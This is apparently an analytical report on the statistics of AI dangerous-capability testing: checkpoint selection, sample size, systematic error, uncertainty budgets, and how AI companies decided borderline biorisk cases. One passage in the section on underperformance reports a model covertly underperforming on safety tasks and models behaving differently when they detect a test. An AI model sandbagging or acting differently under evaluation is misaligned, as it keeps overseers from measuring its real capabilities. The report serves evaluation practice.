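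Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, trained small networks to recognise emotions from recordings of brain activity. They measured the effect of increasing the number of candidate checkpoints from 5 to 80 under two designs. In one, all the recordings for a training run came from a single session with each participant. In the other, training, validation and final scoring used separate sessions.

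| Experiment | Gain on the items used for selection | Gain on other items |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues: best checkpoint against the final one | +1.33 points | +0.05 points |
| Suo and colleagues: 80 candidates against 5, one session | +6.24 | −1.24 |
| Suo and colleagues: 80 candidates against 5, separate sessions, three datasets | +7.95 to +9.08 | +2.75 to +4.47 |

The figures for Suo and colleagues are for the more complex of their two networks. In the first two rows, almost none of the gain carried over to the other items, and the 95% intervals for those items include zero. In the third row, between 30% and 55% of the gain carried over. The two designs also differed in the amount of training data and in other ways, so the experiment does not explain why the results differ. But it does show that a selected checkpoint's advantage is not always luck. In a danger test, a checkpoint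 with an unusually low score may really be somewhat less capable, which a new test can check.

Choosing among checkpoints is much less reliable when the tests are small. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) trained a small model to answer questions by searching, and at first chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. One checkpoint's scores on two datasets fell from 66.7% and 41.7% to 55.6% and 35.0% when it was tested on 500 questions from each, and some neighbouring checkpoints changed places in the ranking. With 36 questions, the 95% interval extends about 16 points on either side of a score near 50%, far more than the gaps between the checkpoints. One version of the training method remained the best on the larger tests, but its average was 30.8% in one set of 500-question results and 23.1% in another. Verma has not resolved this difference,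 and more questions alone would not explain it.

### When questions guide the training

Besides choosing among finished checkpoints, developers adjust prompts, training data or safety training after seeing a score, then run the test again. If they keep the changes that improve the result, the model gradually comes to fit the test questions, even if nobody trains it on them.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for automated searches over prompts and programs. Once a search has used a question to compare candidates, the winner's score on that question no longer estimates its performance on new ones. After the search, the developer freezes a shortlist and brings in separate questions, which the method repeatedly splits into two parts. It uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. In experiments with eleven models on a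 difficult general-knowledge test, reporting the winner's own score could change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped.

The guarantee applies only to the frozen shortlist, and only if the questions have not been used before. A developer who returned to training after seeing the results would need another set of new questions.

### An alert followed by a confirmatory test

A two-stage design needs fewer new questions. The developer runs a small test at every checkpoint and sets its alert level well below the threshold. If a checkpoint triggers an alert, the developer runs a larger test on questions that played no part in training decisions.

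In the running example, 109 or more correct answers out of 200, which fails the rule-out test, could trigger the alert. The confirmatory test could be a rule-out test with 2,000 questions.

- A model with a true score of 65% would miss the alert only about once in 1,000 tests, and would almost never pass the confirmatory test.
- A model at 55% would set off an alert more than half the time, and would then pass the confirmatory test over 99% of the time.
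- A model steady at 45% would set off any alert in 20 tests less than 10% of the time.

Most of the expense therefore goes to testing models near the threshold. The first stage must be the more sensitive one, because the second can correct a false alarm but is not run on models that didn't trigger an alert. Reusing the alert questions is acceptable while the alert level is six points below the threshold, but training choices could still lower scores on those questions, so the release checkpoint should take the confirmatory test whether or not it triggered an alert.

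Companies have used versions of this idea but have not published error rates for it. *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* describes "yellow-line" tests in the company's early rules, which were meant to be easier to run than the "red-line" tests used to decide when stronger safeguards were needed. A model too weak to pass the yellow-line tests would also be too weak to pass the red-line ones. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it follows its early-warning tests with a broader assessment of capabilities and risks. In April 2026, it added "tracked" capability levels in some domains to give earlier notice.

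### Trends and change detection

Because neighbouring checkpoints have similar abilities, a developer can use the whole series to estimate the latest checkpoint's true score. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that a small model's scores on one science test varied over a range of 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints. When they averaged the scores of the final few checkpoints, small models better predicted which training data would suit a larger one. For a 30-task average, the share of correct predictions rose from 68.9% to 71.3%. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes using the same method on 50 checkpoints of an earlier model. The developers then replaced 1,000-question samples with full test sets where they could and dropped some benchmarks as too noisy.

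A plain average of recent scores underestimates a model that is improving. For the model that rises from 50% to 62%, the last ten true scores average about 59.2%, which is below the threshold. Fitting a straight line to the scores avoids this problem if progress is steady. With 20 checkpoints and new questions each time, the standard error at the final checkpoint falls from 3.5 to about 1.5 points, as if that checkpoint had answered almost 1,100 questions. If the checkpoints share their questions, it falls only to about 3 points. The line would also fit poorly after a sudden jump in ability, when an accurate estimate matters most.

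Quickest-change detection is designed for such jumps. Observations follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and the goal is to raise an alarm soon after the change while limiting false alarms. The problem goes back to work by Page in 1954. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes quickest-change detection as a way to monitor models in use. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) mentions a standard method, the cumulative sum (CUSUM), among those for finding changes in accuracy across training checkpoints.

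For the running example, a CUSUM could work as follows:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. After each test, add the score minus 60, in percentage points.
3. If the total is negative, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 6.

A model steady at 55% would set off this alarm in about 3% of 20-test series, compared with 84% for a simple comparison. If the true score jumped to 65%, the alarm would go off within two tests about 84% of the time. The method is slower to detect small changes, since a model at 61% adds only about one point per test to the running total, on average. It also needs new questions, because if scores on a reused set are five points too low, a model with a true score of 65% adds nothing on average.

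Both approaches are better suited to issuing warnings than to clearing a model, because a trend or a running total depends on assumptions about how ability changes between checkpoints. A developer who tests the release version directly does not need those assumptions.

### Naming the release checkpoint in advance

The simplest protection against selection is to decide which checkpoint counts before seeing any scores. The final one is the obvious choice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the company takes snapshots throughout training but reports results from the final ones unless it states otherwise. This convention limits selection only if the developer also decides in advance when training will end. A developer who stops training once the score drops below 60% is still selecting a checkpoint by its score.

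Committing early to the final checkpoint may sacrifice little quality. Chang and colleagues used separate questions to choose the most accurate checkpoint in each of 81 runs. On average, the chosen checkpoint scored 0.01 points lower than the final one (95% interval for the difference, −0.27 to +0.24). These were modest fine-tuning runs, and a developer may have better reasons to return to an earlier checkpoint after longer training with reinforcement learning, where performance can collapse late. The developer could still do so if it ran a separate confirmatory test of the replacement on new questions.

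The developer should log every test, including those of abandoned checkpoints. A regulator could then see whether a reported 58% was the only score or the lowest of 20, and could correct for selection or fit a trend to the scores. The log should give the size of each test and mark which questions had been used on earlier checkpoints.

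## Systematic error that error bars leave out

A log of every checkpoint test can expose selective reporting, but not a problem that lowered every score, such as a badly written prompt. Random error, which *Metric Hub* (2026) defines as fluctuating unpredictably and averaging zero, shrinks as a test gets longer. Systematic error pushes every result in the same direction, and adding questions doesn't change its size.

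Statisticians call the average systematic error the bias. It combines with the standard error as follows:

typical total error = √( bias² + standard error² )

Suppose the model in the running example would average 65% under proper conditions, but a fault in the test lowers its average by eight points, to 57%.

| Questions | 95% interval around a score of 57% | Chance that the interval contains 65% | Typical total error | Chance that a rule-out test clears the model |
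|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% to 64% | 36% | 8.7 points | 22% |
| 2,000 | 54.8% to 59.2% | under 0.1% | 8.1 points | 86% |
| 20,000 | 56.3% to 57.7% | under 0.1% | 8.0 points | over 99% |

The longer tests narrow the interval around the wrong value. They also make false clearance more likely, because the rule-out cut-off rises towards 60% while the scores stay near 57%.

### Weak prompting, tools and compute budgets

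Evaluators can underestimate a model by prompting it badly, withholding tools it would have in real use or stopping it too early. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of stopping early by giving six leading models more tokens than published tests usually allow and letting them submit answers repeatedly.

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, scores rose by an average of 11.9 points between the usual budget and the largest one. The gain was 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether each submission was right and 8.3 points without it. Scores on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, rose by 11.7 points, although this result is based on only 12 problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test that already allows large budgets, the gain was 0.3 points. A task counted as solved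 if any submission was correct, and counting only the first or last submission gave lower scores on most of the tests.

A score that is still rising when the test stops is only a lower bound, as the AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* points out. About 8% of the institute's cyber tasks could be solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. A rule could therefore require evaluators to show how the score changes with the budget.

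The EU's Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation methods, but in a November 2025 comparison of eight companies, the Future of Life Institute found such methods in the published reports of only three. Outside evaluators may also lack the time to find good methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

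Elicitation can also make a score too high if evaluators tune their prompts on the same questions they use for the reported score. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and reporting results on a separate 20–30%. For a 200-question test, that leaves 40 to 60 questions for the final score, with a standard error of 6.4 to 7.8 points. Removing the bias this way roughly doubles the standard error unless the evaluator has more questions.

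### Questions seen in training

A model that saw the test questions in training tends to score too high. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a check on four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a question, and some reproduced other test questions and their answers word for word. Marking the reproduced questions wrong lowered the models' average scores on 20 benchmarks by 1.3 to 16.6 points, and the model that had ranked first fell to last. This adjustment can lower scores too much, because a model might have solved some of those questions anyway, but it also misses any leaked question that the model doesn't reproduce exactly.

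*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an effect of similar size in a controlled experiment. A small model trained on ordinary data plus three copies of six benchmarks scored 10.8 points higher on average than a version trained only on ordinary data.

A model may answer leaked questions correctly, but its score then overstates how well it would do on other questions. On a dangerous-capability test, this makes a false alarm more likely, so the developer has a commercial reason to look for leaked questions.

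### Wrong answer keys and biased graders

If an answer key is wrong, a model loses marks for correct answers. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check and repair Humanity's Last Exam. Eight leading models scored an average of 7 to 10 points higher on the revised version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was wrong. The team used AI models to help find and fix errors, which could have biased the new answers towards the answers models tend to give, although experts made the final decisions.

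In the running example, wrong answer keys on 12% of the questions would lower a score of 65% to about 57%, if the model never matched a wrong key.

Tests of computer code can reject correct solutions or accept incomplete ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI later retracted that advice and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken, with errors of both kinds.

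Automated graders can also be biased, in addition to the random noise they add. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected score as

expected score = a × θ + (1 − b) × (1 − θ)

where θ is the true score, a is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and b is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the grader accepts 85% of correct answers and rejects 95% of wrong ones, a true score of 65% becomes 0.85 × 0.65 + 0.05 × 0.35, or 57%. In a simulation with a less accurate grader, intervals that ignored this bias almost never contained the true score, except at a few values where the two kinds of grading mistake nearly cancelled out.

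Evaluators can estimate a and b by having people mark a sample of answers, then solve the equation for θ. With a sample of 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the corrected score in the example is 65%, with a standard error of about 5.3 points instead of 3.5. The correction removes a bias that the error bar left out, but it also makes the error bar wider. It can still fail if the grader's error rates differ between two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns that using one set of corrections for both models can reverse their ranking with high apparent confidence.

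### Underperformance and validity

A model may also perform below its ability during a test. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks. The International Network's guidance warns that models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test, and can do so without mentioning the test in their output. This error is hard to measure on a dangerous-capability test because evaluators would need to know what the model can really do.

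A test may measure the wrong ability even if its scores are perfectly accurate. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies. In one widely used test, models must find errors that the test's writers inserted into published laboratory protocols, but an attacker could look up the correct version. Written tests also don't measure hands-on skill or access to equipment. Ho and Berg conclude that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous.

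Percentage points can't express this error, because the test and the threshold measure different things. The 2025 laboratory trial illustrates the gap, since novices with leading AI models completed the core tasks about as rarely as novices without them. Ho and Berg note that laboratory trials can also misjudge the danger, overstating it by supplying equipment that an attacker would lack or understating it by ending too soon.

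### The false-precision objection

Critics could argue that statistical standards give false precision. Several of the systematic errors above are two or three times the standard error in the running example, and nobody has measured some of the others. A developer could meet every requirement on sample size and confidence level while testing a badly prompted model. Regulators would then trust the result more than they should, and the developer would have done better to put the effort into elicitation than into extra questions. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) reports that systematic errors often dominate in older sciences too, including particle physics.

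One reply is that random error is the easiest part to deal with, because evaluators can calculate it from results they already have and can predict how much a given number of extra questions will reduce it. They have no similar formula for how much better prompting will reduce systematic error.

Controlling random error also helps evaluators find systematic error. Suppose a developer reports 57%, and an outside evaluator with better prompts and different questions gets 65%. If each test had 200 questions, the difference has a standard error of nearly 5 points, so chance could explain the gap. With 2,000 questions each, it almost certainly could not, and someone would have to find out what differed between the tests. Labelling an interval "sampling error only" also lets readers know that it leaves out systematic error, which they could not tell from 57% alone.

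The objection is a good reason to stop adding questions once systematic error is much larger than sampling error, and to limit the conclusions drawn from a narrow interval. Intervals are still worth reporting, because comparing a score to the threshold without one accounts for neither kind of error.

### An uncertainty budget

Measurement scientists combine the two kinds of error in an uncertainty budget. They list every known source of error, correct for those whose direction and size they can estimate, and express the remaining doubt about each as a standard uncertainty, which is used like a standard error but need not reflect random variation. According to *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024), the main international guide assumes that laboratories have already corrected for all significant systematic effects they recognise.

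If the errors are independent, the total error is the square root of the sum of their squares. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) applies this rule to percentage errors in estimates of the emissions from training AI models. Large errors dominate the total. *Towards Accurate MHz Core Loss Measurements* (2026) lists errors of 1% from an oscilloscope and 2.2% from a voltage probe, which combine to 2.4%. Eliminating the oscilloscope error would only reduce the total to 2.2%.

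A budget for the running example could look like this. The corrections are invented but within the range of the published results.

| Source of error | Correction to the score | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions and inconsistent answers | 0 | 3.5 points |
| Compute budget too small | +6 points | 4 points |
| Wrong answer keys | +3 points | 1.5 points |
| Biased grader | +1 point | 2 points |
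| Questions seen in training | −2 points | 2 points |
| Total | +8 points | 6.2 points |

The corrected score is 65%, with a 95% range from about 53% to 77%. If the budget is right, there is about a 79% chance that the model is at or above the threshold. Using 2,000 questions instead of 200 would reduce the total uncertainty from 6.2 to 5.2 points. Halving the uncertainty about the compute budget would reduce the total uncertainty to 5.1 points, probably at lower cost.

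With the same corrections, a rule-out test at the 5% level would clear a model only if it scored below about 42%, compared with 54% when the test allows for random error alone. Developers of safe models would find the lower cut-off hard to accept, but they could raise it by measuring the systematic errors better. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also says that better measurement should reduce the need for large safety margins.

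The budget assumes that the errors are independent. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found that new benchmarks often copy wrong answers from old ones, so averaging two tests may not cancel out errors that the tests share.

A budget can also omit a source of uncertainty entirely. *Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in chip manufacturing, calls this "dark uncertainty" and says it is more likely to come from unrecognised influences than from the scatter between repeated measurements. The example budget has no entry for deliberate underperformance or for the gap between answering questions and building a weapon. Evaluators should describe such omissions in words, because a made-up number would create the false precision that critics object to.

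### Setting a margin from past errors

The EU's Code requires a developer's safety margin to allow for past inaccuracy. To estimate that inaccuracy, the developer could retest its earlier models on the same questions with today's prompts, tools and compute budgets.

Suppose the original tests scored five models too low by 3, 5, 6, 8 and 13 points. The average error is 7 points, but a 7-point margin would be too small for about half of future models. If the errors follow a bell curve, covering the next model's error 95% of the time takes a margin of about 16 points, before any allowance for the choice of questions. More than half of that margin is needed because the errors vary and five models are too few to show by how much.

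The record has to come from a very similar test. An error of 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro gives little information about the error on a test that behaves like Humanity's Last Exam, where the same change added 11.9 points. Developers also replace tests that have become too easy or turned out to be flawed, and the record then has to start again.

Past errors will probably also understate future ones. The retest may itself stop too early, which would make the measured error too small. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, and they warn that fixed-budget tests may miss more ability as models advance. The developer should therefore treat a margin based on past errors as a minimum, and add to it if the new model's score is still rising at the largest budget tested.

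## How AI companies have decided close cases

In May 2025, Anthropic faced a real case similar to the 57% score, when a trial of its new model, Claude Opus 4, gave a result just below the company's own cut-off for acceptable risk. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards anyway. Few companies had comparable data. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and lists such a trial only for Anthropic.

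### The Claude Opus 4 trial

Anthropic's policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To test whether Opus 4 could do this, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

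Anthropic measured uplift as the average score with the model divided by the average without it. It judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%, and a group using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 42% ± 11%. These averages gave an uplift of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, both below the 2.8 cut-off. Anthropic cleared only Sonnet 4, because it concluded that Opus 4 was too close to the cut-off to rule out the need for ASL-3.

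Anthropic's account of the trial does not define the ±, and the definition matters for groups this small. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the uplift under three possible definitions.

| Meaning of the ± | Opus 4 (uplift 2.53) | Sonnet 4 (uplift 1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between participants, eight per group | 1.7 to 3.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
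| One standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

The interval for Opus 4 includes 2.8 in every row, so Anthropic was right that the trial could not rule out the higher risk. The verdict on Sonnet 4 is less secure, because its interval is entirely below 2.8 only in the first row. The Sonnet 4 group also used an earlier version of the model, which was probably less capable than the released one.

The result depended heavily on the control group. If one of the eight control participants had scored 20 points lower, the group would have averaged 22.5% and the uplift for Opus 4 would have been 2.8.

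No result could have reached the upper cut-off. The control group averaged 25%, so even if everyone who used the model had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been only 4. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was also unreachable if it meant a gap of 80 points, because the largest possible gap was 75. The trial could therefore clear a model or be inconclusive, but it could not have shown what Anthropic defined as significant additional risk.

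### The other tests and the decision

Anthropic also ran automated tests with stated cut-offs. The first two in the table concern biological weapons, and the last two concern a model's ability to do software work on its own.

| Test | Cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, scored on five attempts | Below 50% rules out ASL-3, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
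| 33 questions on biological weapons | Beats experts on more than 80% | 17 questions (52%) | 17 questions (52%) |
| Removing near-duplicate data | 20% of attempts succeed | 15 of 46 (33%) | 8 of 29 (28%) |
| 42 hard software problems, ten runs | Solves more than 50% | 40% | 37% |

The weapons questions gave a clear result despite their small number. The score of 17 out of 33 has a 95% interval of 35% to 67%, which is well below the cut-off. However, Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

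Sonnet 4's virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic noted that the model was below the threshold for ruling in ASL-3 and released it under the weaker ASL-2 safeguards. It also had other evidence, including expert red-teaming that found Sonnet 4 similar to its predecessor. On the duplicate-data test, both models scored above the cut-off, and Anthropic then declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out.

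The results were only part of the reason for the decision on Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already decided after releasing its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to put stronger protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted to have the protections ready before it needed them and to start improving them through use.

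The policy supported the same conclusion. Anthropic explained that the policy required the higher standard unless the company had determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic treated 1.70 as far enough below 2.8 and 2.53 as too close, but it gave no numerical cutoff.

The new safeguards included more than 100 security controls, as well as classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. A company that kept this option would need to set a limit on retests in advance to prevent optional stopping.

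### The policy change of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, adopted in February 2026, gave less weight to such yes-or-no decisions. Anthropic explained the change in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to a small number of partners in April. The company must still address whether a model has crossed the policy's thresholds, which it no longer calls AI Safety Levels, but it may say less about this if it considers the model's safeguards sufficient. It also publishes regular Risk Reports on the overall danger from its models, given their safeguards.

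One reason for the change is that the threshold a model has crossed does not show how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. Another difficulty is that tests become less informative as models approach the maximum score. Mythos Preview reached the top of many of Anthropic's most objective tests, so the company had to rely on trends it called "highly noisy" and staff reports it called subjective.

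Scores near a cut-off can also cross it without any real change in danger. On one virology task with a benchmark of 0.80, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, Mythos Preview 0.81 and Opus 4.7 0.82. Claude Mythos 5 then scored 0.77, so the outcome under a binary rule based on this task would have changed twice. Mythos 5 is more capable than the other three models, and Anthropic attributed its lower score to shorter answers that skipped steps the rubric rewards.

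Critics see the change as a retreat. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse changes made in version 3.0 of its framework, although it describes the framework as comparatively detailed. It finds that companies' frameworks generally have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

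The critics' concern about enforcement is reasonable. Anthropic still has to draw a line when it decides whether to add a particular safeguard. Less emphasis on published cut-offs makes it harder for outsiders to tell where that line is and whether the company has moved it.

### Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1

The newer policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

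For Mythos Preview, some of the evidence was statistically strong despite small samples. More than a dozen experts rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4, and Anthropic would have treated a rating of 4 from at least a third of them as a meaningful signal of CB-2. None gave a 4. If a third of all such experts would give a 4, the chance of getting none among 12 would be less than 1%.

In another trial, 12 biologists used the model to write protocols for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Anthropic's benchmark was fewer than 1.8 critical failures on average, out of a possible 18. The group averaged 4.3, and even the best protocol had two. The control group had only six people, so the trial was less informative about how much the model had helped.

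The wording of CB-2 was a bigger problem than the sample sizes. The threshold referred to "significant help" for threat actors, and Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already provided it. The company said it had meant much more help than that, such as continuous access to a world-leading expert, and planned to revise the text. By June 2026, when Anthropic released Mythos 5, CB-2 required a model to substitute for scarce human expertise. The new wording resembles part of an older version of the policy, so Anthropic did not invent the standard for this model, but it settled the meaning after seeing what its models could do.

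Mythos 5 was a closer case, which Anthropic judged to be "near the border" of CB-2 but not across it. The strongest evidence for CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in which three plant disease specialists and three generalist biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a crop disease. Two of the three generalist teams did better than all the specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

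With six teams, that result is weak evidence. If all the teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. Every team also used the model, so the exercise could not show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Anthropic had other reasons for concern, including red-teamers' assessment that Mythos 5 was the strongest model they had evaluated. As reasons for less concern, it cited the model's poor strategic judgement and weakness at producing new ideas.

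Anthropic released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that restrict frontier biology research, and offered the unrestricted biological capabilities only to vetted users. It did not raise its security standard to match, and acknowledged that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining those capabilities, for example by stealing the model. In 2026, Anthropic chose which measures to add for a model near a higher threshold, whereas in 2025 it had adopted a whole package of deployment and security measures because it could not rule out that a model had reached a lower one.

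Anthropic's decision on automated AI research relied even more on judgement. Mythos 5 scored too high on automated tests for the results to definitively rule out a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, because it did not seem close to replacing senior researchers and because progress had not doubled in speed. The evidence on speed included internal measures that the company does not publish. METR, which tested the model externally, reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's.

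Anthropic also placed the next version, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2 "with some uncertainty", and kept the same biological safeguards on its public counterpart, Fable 5.1. An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed that the model was probably below the threshold, but criticised Anthropic for relying on subjective evaluations that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. It also criticised Anthropic for disclosing no third-party assessment of these risks.

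Anthropic now treats a strong model as having reached the CB-1 threshold unless there is compelling evidence otherwise. In 2025, it did not apply the stricter safeguards to Claude Sonnet 4, but it later gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as the larger Opus 5.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2025, OpenAI made a decision much like the one on Opus 4. As a precaution, it treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and run code, as having reached its High threshold for biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI applied the same burden of proof at a higher threshold in August 2026, when it said it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra.

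An earlier OpenAI result shows how the choice of test format can hide an increase in ability. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, the same as its predecessor, o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) points out that OpenAI had used an easier format with one correct answer per question. When the test's designers, SecureBio, ran both models in their recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models may have been near the ceiling of the easier version, in which case more questions of the same kind would not have revealed the difference.

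Google DeepMind has used its alert thresholds to act before a model reaches a critical capability level. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology results were harder to judge. Google DeepMind compared the model with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. On one of the six, the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model had.

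### What STREAM asks companies to report

Reed and colleagues were checking company reports against a standard called STREAM. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. It has 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, several of them statistical. Developers should:

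- state the number of test items and how they selected any subset
- give a measure of uncertainty, with the confidence level of any interval, and the number of runs
- state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out
- describe what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion, and whether they registered it in advance.

STREAM covers the quality of reporting, so it sets no minimum sample size or maximum error rate. A developer could meet every criterion with a 20-question test, but readers could see from the report that the result was weak evidence.

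Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. Each report omitted information that another included. For the virology troubleshooting test, OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without confidence intervals, while Google DeepMind gave labelled intervals but no human scores.

| Report | Most criteria at least partly met for any one test |
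|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

None of the three reports specified what evidence would have changed its conclusions. Anthropic had published cut-offs for individual tests, but not how it would combine the results into a decision. OpenAI set indicative thresholds internally but did not include them in its report.

The scoring covers only spring 2025 and involved judgement, although the team discussed every rating together and invited the companies to object. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview gives group sizes and a benchmark for each of its main biological tests, which addresses part of the criticism. STREAM's first version does not score uplift trials, so the undefined ± in the Opus 4 trial did not lower Anthropic's score.

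### Caution or discretion?

Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 was sound. The interval included the cut-off, the possible harm was severe, and the company accepted safeguards that might prove unnecessary. It also gave its decision-makers the scores of every version tested, which reduced the risk of choosing a flattering score. The precautions for ChatGPT Agent and Fable 5 also went beyond what the companies believed they had proved necessary.

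There are also good reasons not to bind a company to one number. The upper cut-off in the Opus 4 trial was impossible to reach, so applying it strictly would have made the trial useless for detecting danger. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may be justified in weighing all the evidence together while the science is still developing.

But the procedure would also have allowed less cautious choices. Anthropic could have argued that 2.53 was below 2.8 and that every participant's plan contained critical failures. The requirement that a model be "sufficiently far below" the threshold made that argument harder, but the company decided what the phrase meant. It used the same discretion less cautiously when it released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 with virology scores in the middle zone. By the standard it applied to Opus 4, a model "near the border" of CB-2 would have been hard to describe as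 sufficiently far below it.

The cautious decisions are therefore evidence of how the companies behaved, but much weaker evidence that their rules would restrain them under stronger commercial pressure. A company can publish in advance the result that would normally trigger safeguards and still keep room for judgement. It would then have to explain any departure, and outsiders could see whether departures usually favoured release.

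### Warning levels set in advance

A June 2026 proposal, prompted by the Mythos 5 decision, would limit this discretion by adding intermediate warning levels. Companies would keep the highest thresholds as red lines and commit in advance to protective measures at several levels below them.

The argument starts from an imbalance in the evidence needed for each verdict. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone build and release a novel biological weapon. A company needs evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but it can point to one missing step to conclude that the model has not. This favours "not crossed" even if everyone acts in good faith.

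Warning levels would instead depend on things a company can measure, such as how much time a model saves on one step or how often people have to correct it. Once a model reached a level, the company would have to justify not acting. In the Mythos 5 exercise, graders estimated that the teams finished in two days what would otherwise have taken 40 to 95 working days. Even the lowest estimate would have exceeded a trigger set at a tenfold saving.

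More levels would also mean more thresholds that a score could fall near, each with the same sampling problems as a single threshold. Mistakes would do less harm if each level added only a modest safeguard, such as extra monitoring or restricted access to one kind of biological work. Companies would still need to set the sample size and decision rule for each level. A trigger based on time saved, for example, could depend on a few graders' guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI.

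## Drug approval as a model

Drug companies run their own trials, profit from favourable results and sometimes get them by luck. Regulators therefore put the burden of proof on the company and agree the analysis with it before the trial begins. This leaves drug companies much less discretion in close cases than AI companies have had.

### What a drug company has to prove

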